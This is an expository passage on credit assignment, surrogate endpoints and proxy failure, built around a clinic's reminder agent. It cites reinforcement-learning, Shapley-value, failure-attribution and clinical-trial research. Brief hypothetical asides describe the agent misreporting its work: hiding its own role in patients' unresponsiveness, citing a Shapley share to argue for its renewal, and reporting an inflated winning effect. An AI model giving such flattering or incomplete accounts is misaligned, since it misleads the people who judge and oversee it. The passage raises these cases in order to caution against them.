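The hindsight information must be independent of the action, given what the agent knew when it acted. A strike meets this condition because the agent's texts don't cause strikes. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the credit remains unbiased and the variance of the return minus the baseline is never higher than with an ordinary baseline.

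A delivery receipt from the phone company doesn't meet this condition. Everyone with a receipt got a text, so the baseline becomes 80% for patients with receipts and 75% for the rest. Sending and not sending both now get an average credit of zero, because the 5-point effect has moved into the baseline, where it counts as luck. Mesnard and colleagues compare the result to learned helplessness, because the agent would learn that its choices make no difference.

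Less obvious leaks can hide the effects of bad work. If a rude text annoys patients and the hindsight record includes "patient was annoyed", the baseline drops for those patients, and the text gets no blame. An agent that writes its own reports can do the same by listing "unresponsive patients" among the month's difficulties without mentioning that its messages made them unresponsive.

Mesnard and colleagues train a neural network to identify influences on the return that are unrelated to the agent's action, so a person doesn't have to list them. The network summarises the whole episode and is trained to make the summary useful for predicting the return. A second network predicts the agent's action from the summary. Training penalises the summary if it makes this prediction more accurate than one based only on the information the agent had before acting.

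They tested this on a task called Key-to-Door. The agent can pick up a key in one room, for no reward, then collect apples in a second room and open a door in a third if it has the key. Opening the door earns a reward of 1, while each apple earns either 1 or 10, depending on the episode. The rewards from the apples make the key's effect hard to detect. A standard method needed around three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the new method quickly and consistently learned to open it.

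In a simpler task with adjustable noise, the standard method became much worse as the noise increased, while the new one hardly changed. But with very little noise, the new method lost some performance because its summary still contained traces of the action, so it attributed to chance some of the reward that the action had produced. Relaxing the independence penalty made performance far worse. The independence condition therefore matters in practice, and even a system trained to meet it may not fully do so.

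### Removing one contributor

Better credit for the agent's own steps doesn't settle how much the receptionist contributed. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied a similar problem in large groups of learning programs. Their *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares three rewards in a task where agents choose among seven nights to attend. One divides each night's reward equally among those who came, and another gives every agent the reward of the whole group. The third is now usually known as the *difference reward*:

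*D*ᵢ = *G*(everyone) − *G*(everyone, with agent *i* removed)

*G* is the result for the group. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent *i* does, so any action that raises *D*ᵢ raises *G* by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* uses the term "factored" for rewards that are aligned with the group's result in this way. If every agent's reward is *G*, the rewards are also factored, but each one varies with everything the other agents do. The subtracted term removes some of that noise, much as a baseline does.

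Wolpert and Tumer called their version the Wonderful Life utility because it resembles the difference the agent's existence makes to the group's result. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) explains that the second term describes a virtual state, in which the agent's action and everything it affected are set to zero and the rest stays as it was. Using this utility therefore requires calculating the result of a situation that never occurred. Another version, which *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls the Aristocrat utility, replaces the agent's action with its average action.

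The virtual state leaves out how other people would respond to the agent's absence. If the clinic really switched its agent off, the receptionist would probably phone more people, and attendance would fall by less than *D*ᵢ. The difference reward is a good way to train an agent within a group, but the clinic shouldn't use it to forecast what it would lose by cancelling the contract.

### Dividing ten points of attendance

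Suppose the clinic randomly assigns patients to four groups. Attendance is 75% with no contact, 80% with a reminder from the agent, 83% with a phone call from the receptionist, and 85% with both. The reminder alone adds 5 percentage points, the call alone adds 8, and together they add 10.

| Way of counting | Reminder | Call | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Each added last | 2 | 5 | 7 |
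| Shapley value | 3.5 | 6.5 | 10 |

If the agent and the receptionist each report their solo effect, the two effects add up to 13 points, 3 more than the actual combined gain of 10. The second row shows difference rewards instead. The reminder adds 2 points for patients who also get a call (85 − 83), and the call adds 5 for patients who also get a reminder (85 − 80), so 3 of the 10 points are credited to neither.

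The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, averages over the orders in which contributors could have joined. The reminder adds 5 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its share is 3.5. The call adds 8 or 5, so its share is 6.5. With *n* contributors, the share of contributor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*Z*|! (*n* − |*Z*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*Z* with *i*) − *f*(*Z*)]

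The sum runs over every group *Z* that doesn't contain *i*. The function *f* gives the result a group achieves, and the fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of *Z* come before *i*.

Shapley shares always add up to the total, give equal shares to interchangeable contributors, and give nothing to a contributor who never changes the result. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these three properties and is also additive, meaning that the shares for two results combined equal the sum of the shares for each. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, mistakenly say that the first three properties are enough to single it out. A clinic might not care about additivity, and other rules have the first three properties. One is to split the 10 points in proportion to the solo effects, which gives 3.8 and 6.2.

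The right row depends on the clinic's decision. If the clinic intends to keep the receptionist and is deciding whether to renew the agent's contract, the relevant figure is 2, which is what the clinic would lose without the agent if she carried on as before. A clinic that has neither and can afford only one should compare 5 with 8. The Shapley value suits a clinic that wants to divide a bonus of fixed size. An agent that cites its Shapley share of 3.5 to support its own renewal overstates its case, even though the arithmetic is correct.

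The shares are also imprecise. With 500 patients in each of the four groups, the 95% interval is about 0.1 to 6.9 points for the reminder's share and about 3.1 to 9.9 points for the call's. Each additional contributor doubles the number of groups, so a full calculation for ten contributors requires 1,024 groups.

### Why no division is the true one

The shares depend on how the clinic counts contributors. Suppose its agent is two programs, one that writes the reminders and one that sends them, and neither achieves anything without the other. If the clinic counts them separately, the two programs get 1.5 points each and the receptionist gets 7. The agent's total falls from 3.5 points to 3, although every patient behaved as before.

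Asking what caused each visit does not avoid this problem. The usual starting point is the *but-for test*, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If neither contact puts anyone off and no patient needs both, then out of every 100 patients who get both, 2 come only because of the reminder, 5 come only because of the call, and 3 would have come with either. For those 3, neither action passes the test, since the other would have been enough. They account for the 3 points missing from the second row of the table.

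Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions of *actual causation* that handle such cases better. A well-known one, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, applies the but-for test while holding some other facts at their actual values. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses an awkward case for this definition. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin, who has decided to add poison only if the antidote is already there, then adds the poison, and the victim survives. With the poison held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it.

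Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it chose. They then compared definitions in simulations of the card game Goofspiel. Correcting for the problems they had identified changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on how they converted causes into responsibility. They also want a rule that an agent can't exploit. In particular, an agent should not be able to reduce its share of the blame by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change for a better outcome.

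Even with an agreed definition, the counterfactual for a particular case may be unknowable. Different causal models can predict the same frequencies but give different answers about what would have happened to patient 731. The clinic already has this problem, since its trial would give the same result whether 50 patients were helped and none deterred, or 70 were helped and 20 deterred. Triantafyllou and colleagues have to assume a particular class of causal models to proceed.

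Li and colleagues set out four requirements for credit. Every action that is a cause of the outcome should get some credit, and no other action should get any. Credit should be larger when the behaviour used for comparison is more probable, and larger when the action has a bigger effect. They prove that a version of the Shapley value meets all four requirements when it treats the actions in a single episode as the contributors. The requirements rule out many bad schemes but don't determine which behaviour to use for comparison. This behaviour, which they call the baseline policy, could be random action, a fixed older policy or the agent's own usual behaviour. In training, they use the agent's own behaviour. An agent that always sends everyone the same text then gets no credit for any of its texts, however many patients they bring in, because its action never differs from the baseline.

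An example from Li and colleagues shows that the credit an action gets can depend heavily on what is being measured. An agent's first action leads to one of two branches. In one branch, its last action decides whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0, and in the other a coin toss decides. An agent that acts at random averages 0.5 on both branches, so an ordinary baseline gives the first action no credit either way. Li and colleagues think the first action deserves more credit when it led to a success that the agent's own later choice produced. Neither answer seems wrong, because the ordinary baseline measures whether choosing that branch raises this agent's average, while their method measures what contributed to one particular success.

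### Asking a language model who made the mistake

Developers of systems with several language-model agents have a more practical version of the problem. When such a system gets a task wrong, somebody has to read a long log to work out where to make repairs. A language model might do this instead.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a test built from 184 failures by 127 systems. Most of the logs came from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm. The rest, which were much longer, came from a hand-built system called Magentic-One. Three experts labelled the *decisive error* in each log, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They judged this by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled these by discussion.

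The language model GPT-4o then tried to find the same errors. It identified the agent most accurately when shown the whole log at once (53.5%), and the step most accurately when shown the log one step at a time (14.2%). Random guessing would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so GPT-4o was useful for finding the agent and nearly useless for finding the step. On the longest logs, step accuracy was close to zero. The models did better in aggregate, since every method correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that made decisive errors most often.

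Later work has improved on this considerably. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) also used GPT-4o, but first had it map which steps used information from which earlier ones. This narrowed the log to at most four candidate steps, and GPT-4o then judged whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) simply prompted five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

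Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that Who&When is harder than necessary because its logs contain only what the agents wrote, not what they were given to read. They estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. Their own test has 220 failures with full records.

| Work | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When, both kinds | 53.5% | 14.2% |
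| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When, shorter | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| | Who&When, longer | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five recent models | Who&When, shorter | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| | Who&When, longer | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Chen and colleagues | Own test, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |

Recent models with a plain prompt do about as well as GPT-4o did with elaborate help. The comparison is rough because, judging from the percentages in their results, Zheng and colleagues tested on only about 63 shorter logs and 28 longer ones, so a single longer log changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. Accuracy at identifying the right step is never much above 50% in the table.

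Part of the shortfall may come from the limited information given to the models. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system from their records, accuracy fell to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. Letting the program test its diagnosis by rerunning the failed system from a suspect step raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. These figures are also for models given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, which a deployed agent usually doesn't have, accuracy was 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

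Zheng and colleagues suspect that models have information they don't use. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models, and the classifiers found the failing step much more often than the models did when prompted. For one model with seven billion parameters, the classifier was 48% accurate on the shorter logs, compared with at most 14% for prompting. But the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the same kind and the prompted models weren't, so some of the gain may come from learning how the experts label.

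The labels are open to dispute. Suppose the clinic's agent books a patient into the wrong slot and the receptionist, whose job is to check bookings, misses it. Zhang and colleagues would call the agent's error decisive because it came first. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker who was responsible for catching the mistake, so they would call the receptionist's error decisive. A model that learned one rule would be marked wrong in this case under the other.

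In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. The paper concludes that earlier tests made models look bad by allowing only one right answer. The researchers ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared this with the experts' ranking. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from the hand-built system, against 0.13 for random ranking. But the researchers changed the models as well as the scoring, so they can't attribute the improvement over earlier tests to the scoring alone.

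All of these tests start from runs already known to have failed. They do not help divide credit for a success, and an agent that wrongly believes it succeeded would have no reason to look for a mistake.

### What a deployed agent usually lacks

Each method depends on something that a research setting supplies and a clinic may not.

| Method | What it needs | What the clinic has |
|---|---|---|
| Whole return with a baseline | Many episodes, with some randomness in the choices | A few thousand patients a month |
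| Counterfactual Credit Assignment | The same, and facts that the action could not have influenced | Strikes and weather, but few facts about how patients felt |
| Difference reward | The result with one contributor removed | A hold-out group, if it runs one |
| Shapley value | The result for every combination of contributors | Four groups for two contributors, and too few patients for ten |
| Shapley value for one episode | A simulator that can replay the episode with other actions | No way to replay a patient's week |
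| Failure attribution by a language model | A full log, and knowledge that the task failed | The log at once, and attendance days later |

A learned *outcome model* can replace a simulator. It predicts what would happen under actions that nobody took, so the credit it assigns is only as accurate as its predictions. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a data-analysis agent at a large e-commerce company. The agent's working text grows too long, so a separate policy decides how much of each tool's output to keep. If the policy cuts something important, the agent has to run the tool again. The outcome model estimates how much harm each cut will do by comparing the predicted result with the result expected if the full output had been kept.

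To prepare, Lin and colleagues ran every query five times without any cuts to learn how many tool calls it normally needs, and people verified the answers to all 120 queries. They ignored the outcome model for the first 20 training episodes and then phased it in. They also kept a penalty that falls equally on all the tools in use, so training would still get a rough signal if the model was wrong. The model's predictions of repeated calls on episodes it had not seen had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual counts, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

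Lin and colleagues could check the model against real repetitions because the company can rerun a database query. The clinic can't rerun a patient's week, but it can train an outcome model on the front desk's arrivals list, including patients randomly chosen to receive no message. If it trained the model on the agent's log instead, where every attendance after a message appears as "secured", the model would learn that messages cause all the visits that follow them. Any credit calculated from its predictions would then reproduce the agent's original claim, despite the more sophisticated method.

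## Choosing a proxy for an outcome that is slow or hidden

The clinic's agent uses "confirmed" replies as a proxy because the front desk's list arrives too late to help it choose tonight's reminder. Other outcomes take even longer to learn. The clinic may not know for months whether a patient got the care they needed, and if the patient moves away, it may never find out.

Medical researchers have long used such stand-ins, which they call *surrogate endpoints*. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, explains that a rare or distant outcome requires a large or long trial, and that measuring the true outcome may be invasive, uncomfortable or expensive. Economists have the same difficulty. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give the example of officials who must decide on class sizes long before the pupils have jobs, so they look at test scores.

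Online companies constantly have to choose proxies for slow outcomes. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Their standard problem was to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change in ranking would affect daily use six months later.

### Replies that predict attendance without producing it

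In the clinic's records, 60% of patients reply to the reminder. Of those, 90% attend, compared with 65% of the rest, so overall attendance is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 80%. Replies therefore help predict attendance, and the receptionist could use them to decide whom to phone.

The agent wants to use it for a different purpose, to choose between wordings. Suppose it tries a new text that patients can answer with one tap, and replies rise to 80%. The old relation predicts attendance of 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 85%. But when the front desk's figures arrive, attendance is still 80%.

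| Patients, out of every 100 | Attend with the old wording | Attend with the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who reply to either wording | 54 | 54 |
| 20 who reply only to the new wording | 13 | 13 |
| 20 who reply to neither | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 80 | 80 |

The 20 extra people replied because the new text was easier to answer, and then did what they would have done anyway. Nobody falsified a record. Replies were correlated with attendance in the old data because organised people tend to do both, and the new wording didn't make anyone more organised.

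If the clinic could observe whether patients remember their appointments, that would probably be a better proxy, because a reminder works largely by making people remember. But *Doubly-robust evaluation of high-dimensional surrogate markers* (2020) points out that a variable can capture a treatment's effect without being part of how the treatment works. For instance, patients who remember might also book a parking space, so bookings would rise along with attendance even though the reminder doesn't work through them. Bookings would stop being a useful proxy if the agent began booking the spaces itself.

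The clinic can't tell from its old records which kind of proxy it has, because those records would look the same if the extra repliers were going to attend 90% of the time. The only way to find out is to change the wording and wait to see how many patients arrive.

### Prentice's criterion

Prentice wanted to reserve the word "surrogate" for measures that can replace the true outcome in a comparison of treatments. His definition is that a test for any effect of the treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for any effect on the true outcome. To make this usable he gave a condition, which for a simple yes-or-no outcome is

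P(*Y* | *S*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

Here *Y* is the outcome, *S* is the surrogate and *A* is the action. Given the surrogate, knowing the action must not improve the prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also be related to the outcome, since otherwise it could change without the outcome changing.

The clinic's replies fail this test. Among patients who reply, 90% attend with the old wording and about 84% (67 of 80) attend with the new one, so estimating a replier's chance of attending still requires knowing which text they received.

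The condition is hard to meet even with a carefully chosen measure. Prentice discusses using "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening trials. The category has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death. It also has to be narrow enough that, once a woman has an advanced cancer, her risk of death is the same whether or not she was screened. Each requirement makes the other harder to satisfy.

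A surrogate is also justified only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be suitable for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general, and cited a large American trial in which the intervention group improved on blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

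Meeting the condition doesn't prove causation either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that Prentice's criteria leave out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, such as the organised habits of the clinic's patients.

### The surrogate paradox

The new wording was useless but harmless. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) discusses a more worrying possibility, known as the *surrogate paradox*, in which an action improves the surrogate and the surrogate is strongly and positively correlated with the outcome, but the action makes the outcome worse.

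Suppose the clinic's agent tries a third text: "Reply now or we may release your slot." Again 80 of every 100 patients reply, and 67 of them attend. But some of the 20 who don't reply assume they have lost their appointments, so only 8 of the 20 come instead of 13. Attendance falls from 80% to 75%. The reply rate is up by 20 points, and replies look like a better predictor of attendance than before, since 84% of repliers attend compared with 40% of the others.

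*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the action must not lower the surrogate, and the action must not worsen the outcome among people with the same surrogate value. The threatening text meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because it keeps away people who never reply. An agent that sees only replies can check only the second condition.

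An early measure can mislead when a hidden cause affects both it and the later outcome, even if an action's whole effect on the outcome passes through that measure. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of free time: people who have more of it use a service more this week and are also more likely to keep using it. Someone who ignores this will overestimate how much an extra hour of use improves retention. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this mistake can lead to a change that raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

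### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known real case comes from heart medicine. Doctors knew that frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were a warning sign of sudden death, and several drugs suppress these beats. One of these drugs, flecainide, was already approved in the United States for a more serious rhythm disorder when a trial began to test whether suppressing the extra beats would save lives. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* dates the approval to 1985 and the start of the trial to 1987.

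The investigators admitted only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so they had confirmed the effect on the proxy before they randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals for flecainide and a second drug, encainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

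| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance of heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% in the treated group and 3.5% in the comparison group, or about five extra deaths for every 100 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early and could not say how the drugs had done the damage. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because more patients were dying on it. An automated prescriber that judged its results by heart-monitor readings would have recorded these treatments as successes despite the extra deaths.

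The result applies to a particular group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied it too widely, to people with heart conditions that the trial had not studied. So even evidence about the true outcome should be applied cautiously to different patients.

At online companies, effects rarely seem to change direction between the short and the long run. Most of the workshop's participants thought so, and Sigerson and colleagues quote a Microsoft team that could not find a single experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and similar material. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

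The evidence for "rare" is limited. Companies run few long experiments, and they usually stop a change early if it looks very bad. Many of the comparisons are also between early and later readings of the same measure, and predicting one from the other is easier than predicting attendance from replies.

### Combining several early measures

One early measure is easy to move by itself. Athey and colleagues combine several into a *surrogate index*, which is the outcome one would predict from all of them together. The method uses two sets of data. The experiment records who got the treatment and what happened soon afterwards, but not the late outcome. Older records contain the early measures and the late outcome, but not the treatment. The analyst first uses the older records to estimate

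μ(*s*, *x*) = average outcome among people with early measures *s* and background *x*

and then calculates this prediction for everyone in the experiment. If the treatment was random, the estimated effect is the average prediction in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

Suppose the clinic can also see whether a patient has added the appointment to a phone calendar, and that only patients who reply ever add it.

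| Early signs | Attendance in old records | Patients per 100, old wording | Patients per 100, one-tap wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply and calendar entry | 94% | 50 | 50 |
| Reply only | 70% | 10 | 30 |
| Neither | 65% | 40 | 20 |
| Predicted attendance | | 80% | 81% |

The index predicts a gain of 1 point, whereas replies alone predicted 5 and the true gain was zero. The index does better because the one-tap text produced replies without calendar entries, and in the old records such replies were only weakly related to the outcome. Athey and colleagues make the same point about clickbait advertisements, which attract clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Combining clicks with the time people then spend on the seller's website reduces the error.

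The method needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Among people in the experiment with the same background, who gets the treatment must have nothing to do with how they would fare with it or without it. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy.** This is Prentice's condition, applied to the whole set of early measures. The treatment must not affect the outcome by any route that the measures miss.
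- **Comparability.** The same early signs must mean the same expected outcome in the old records and in the experiment. The old records must also include people with every combination of signs that turns up in the experiment.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) puts the second and third assumptions more simply. The relation between early and late outcomes has to be the same in the treated and control groups, and from one experiment to another. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions have no testable implications in the two sets of data the method uses, so those data cannot show that the assumptions hold. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) warns that treatments commonly affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. If the agent's next text adds the calendar entry automatically, the clinic's index will be as wrong as the replies were.

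Still, the index has done well in some real tests. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training experiment in California whose nine-year results they already had. They hid the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and who had received training at three others. An index built from the first six quarters gave estimates close to the true nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. They hope researchers will build a library of indices that have passed such tests. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from those based on a company's actual revenue over 18 months. Using revenue from the first one to six months directly to choose whom to target did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

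The evidence from Netflix is more mixed than its headline figure suggests. Sigerson and colleagues report that, in 200 experiments there, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) adds that 79% of the changes that would have been launched using the index also passed at two months, and that the index identified 65% of all the changes that passed. These three figures imply that only about one change in ten passed at two months, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month decision about 90% of the time.

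The smaller standard errors are correct if the assumptions hold, but they don't include the uncertainty about whether the assumptions are true. Many of the workshop's participants doubted the assumptions for their own platforms. They preferred to learn the relation between the early measure and the outcome from past experiments that deliberately changed the early measure, and they often found it hard to improve on a simple early reading of the outcome itself.

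### Accepting, re-testing and retiring a proxy

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments. This is also true of a single proxy, so the clinic should test replies as a proxy by changing something and waiting for the true outcome.

In the old records, each extra point in the reply rate goes with 0.25 points of attendance (0.90 − 0.65). The one-tap wording raises replies by 20 points, which would predict a 5-point gain in attendance. To test this, the clinic randomly assigns 1,000 patients to each wording. If 800 attend in both groups, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −3.5 to 3.5 points, which excludes the predicted gain. The clinic should then stop using replies to choose wordings. It can still use them to decide whom to phone, but it will need new attendance rates for people who reply to the new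 text.

A proxy that passes with one wording may have passed by chance, so it is better to try several wordings and check whether those that raise replies most also raise attendance most. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) develops this kind of check for clinical trials. Sigerson and colleagues describe two easy mistakes. The first is to measure replies and attendance in the same patients. If one group happens to contain keener patients, both measures will be high, so they can appear to move together across trials even when no wording has any effect. Measuring replies in a random half of each group and attendance in the other half removes this false agreement. The second mistake is to end every trial that starts badly, which would leave the clinic with plenty of evidence about wordings that raise replies and hardly any about wordings that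 lower them.

After accepting the proxy, the clinic needs to keep collecting true outcomes. Suppose matching replies to the front desk's list takes staff time, so each month somebody checks a random 400 people who replied and a smaller number who didn't. The second group matters because the threatening text did its harm among people who didn't reply. Attendance is itself a proxy for care, so somebody should also occasionally read the notes of a few dozen patients who attended to see whether a clinician saw them.

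The clinic should write down in advance what result would end the proxy's use, because a manager who likes the current results can usually find a reason to wait another month. For example, it might stop using replies as the proxy if fewer than 348 of a month's 400 repliers (87%) attended. If the true rate is still 90%, this rule raises a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate has fallen to 84%, the clinic will detect the drop about 95% of the time.

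A new kind of action calls for a new test whatever the monthly figures show. Cancer researchers often use the time until a tumour grows as a stand-in for survival. For checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* reports a correlation of only 0.42 between effects on the two, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.81. Sigerson and colleagues say that an index learned from experiments with notifications could be very misleading for experiments with ranking. One participant described an even simpler way to break a proxy. A company finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. (How a proxy fails under this sort of pressure is a subject of its own.)

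The approval should also have an end date, say six months away, after which the agent may not use replies to choose wordings unless somebody has repeated the randomised test. An end date helps because people often postpone a check when nothing seems wrong. If the proxy fails the test or the approval lapses, the agent goes back to waiting for the arrivals list, and the clinic reviews every wording it has adopted based on replies since the last successful test.

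## How a proxy fails when it is optimised

Monthly checks can show the clinic that a proxy has stopped working, but by then the agent may have relied on it for weeks, so it would help to know in advance which uses are likely to break it. The danger comes from optimising the proxy, which means searching for whatever scores highest, either by picking the highest-scoring of several drafts or by training the agent to produce high-scoring ones. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this search can weaken the relation between a proxy and the intended outcome: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together but need different remedies.

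### Regressional: high scores contain lucky errors

A measured score is a true value plus an error, so selecting for high scores selects for both high true values and errors that raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of their four types of proxy failure, because it happens with any inexact measure.

Let *V* be how far a wording's true effect lies above the average wording's, and let *Z* be the error in measuring it. The clinic sees only the sum, *M* = *V* + *Z*. Suppose *V* and *Z* are independent and follow the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, and one wording has *M* = 3. Since *V* and *Z* are interchangeable, each accounts for half of the 3 on average, so the expected value of *V* is 1.5.

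If the variances differ, the expected true value is

*M* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*Z*))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that a high measurement overstates the expected true value when true values and errors are independent and normally distributed. If both have a mean of zero and the error has three times the variance of the true values, a measurement of 3 implies an expected true value of only 0.75.

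The bias grows with the number of options. Suppose the clinic tests one wording a month for ten months, and every wording has a true effect of exactly 5 points. Each test splits 2,000 patients evenly, so each estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best-looking wording will show an effect of about 5 + 1.54 × 1.9 = 7.9 points on average. If the agent reported that figure, it would overstate the effect by more than half, even though the trials were properly randomised and no record was altered.

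Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They considered a choice among three options and measured the expected disappointment, which is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. In a 2007 correction, they reported that an error in their simulation had made the problem look smaller than it is.

| Gap between neighbouring true values (error has standard deviation 1) | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
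|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

So even a clinic that usually picks the right wording should expect it to do worse than its trial suggested.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The clinic can apply them by comparing the spread of its ten estimates with the known error. If the estimates' standard deviation is about 1.9 points, error alone explains the spread, and the best estimate for the winner is the average of 5. If it is 2.7, the variance is twice what error would produce, so about half of it reflects real differences. The clinic should then halve the winner's lead over the average and expect about 6.5 points instead of 7.9. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat because it can be corrected in this way.

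Fresh data removes the bias without that calculation. If the clinic tests the winner again on next month's patients, the new error will not have influenced the choice, so the expected result is 5. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt published in 2010, uses the same idea in reinforcement learning. An agent that values its options by the highest of several noisy estimates will overvalue them. Double Q-learning therefore keeps two sets of estimates, using one to choose an action and the other to value it.

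The sign of a regressional failure is that winners score lower on a retest, and the drop is larger when more options competed. On average, the winner is still at least as good as the options it beat.

### Extremal: high scores lie outside the old data

Suppose the clinic's records cover patients who got between zero and three reminders, and attendance rose steadily with each reminder, from 75% to 81%. A formula fitted to these records adds 2 points per reminder and predicts 95% attendance for ten reminders. An agent that maximises the formula's prediction will send ten, but many patients will have blocked the number by the fifth.

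Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for such failures. The formula may be too simple, missing a curve in the relationship that is too slight to notice in the old range but matters beyond it, or the process may change, as when patients block the number. Their example of such a change is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

*Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolation and adds that the change can be sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate than regressional error. Shrinking the estimate won't help much, because the clinic would calculate the shrinkage from patients who never had ten reminders.

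Here the outcome rises with the proxy over the familiar range, then levels off or falls while the proxy keeps rising. The top-scoring actions also look unlike any in the records. The clinic can check for such actions before it has any outcomes. For instance, its software could hold back any plan with more than three reminders until somebody has tested it.

### Causal: raising the proxy leaves the outcome alone

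The one-tap text that brought in more replies but no more patients failed in a different way. It wasn't extreme, and its reply rate would have been just as high in a retest. The agent had raised replies in a way that didn't affect attendance, so replies no longer predicted attendance as they had before.

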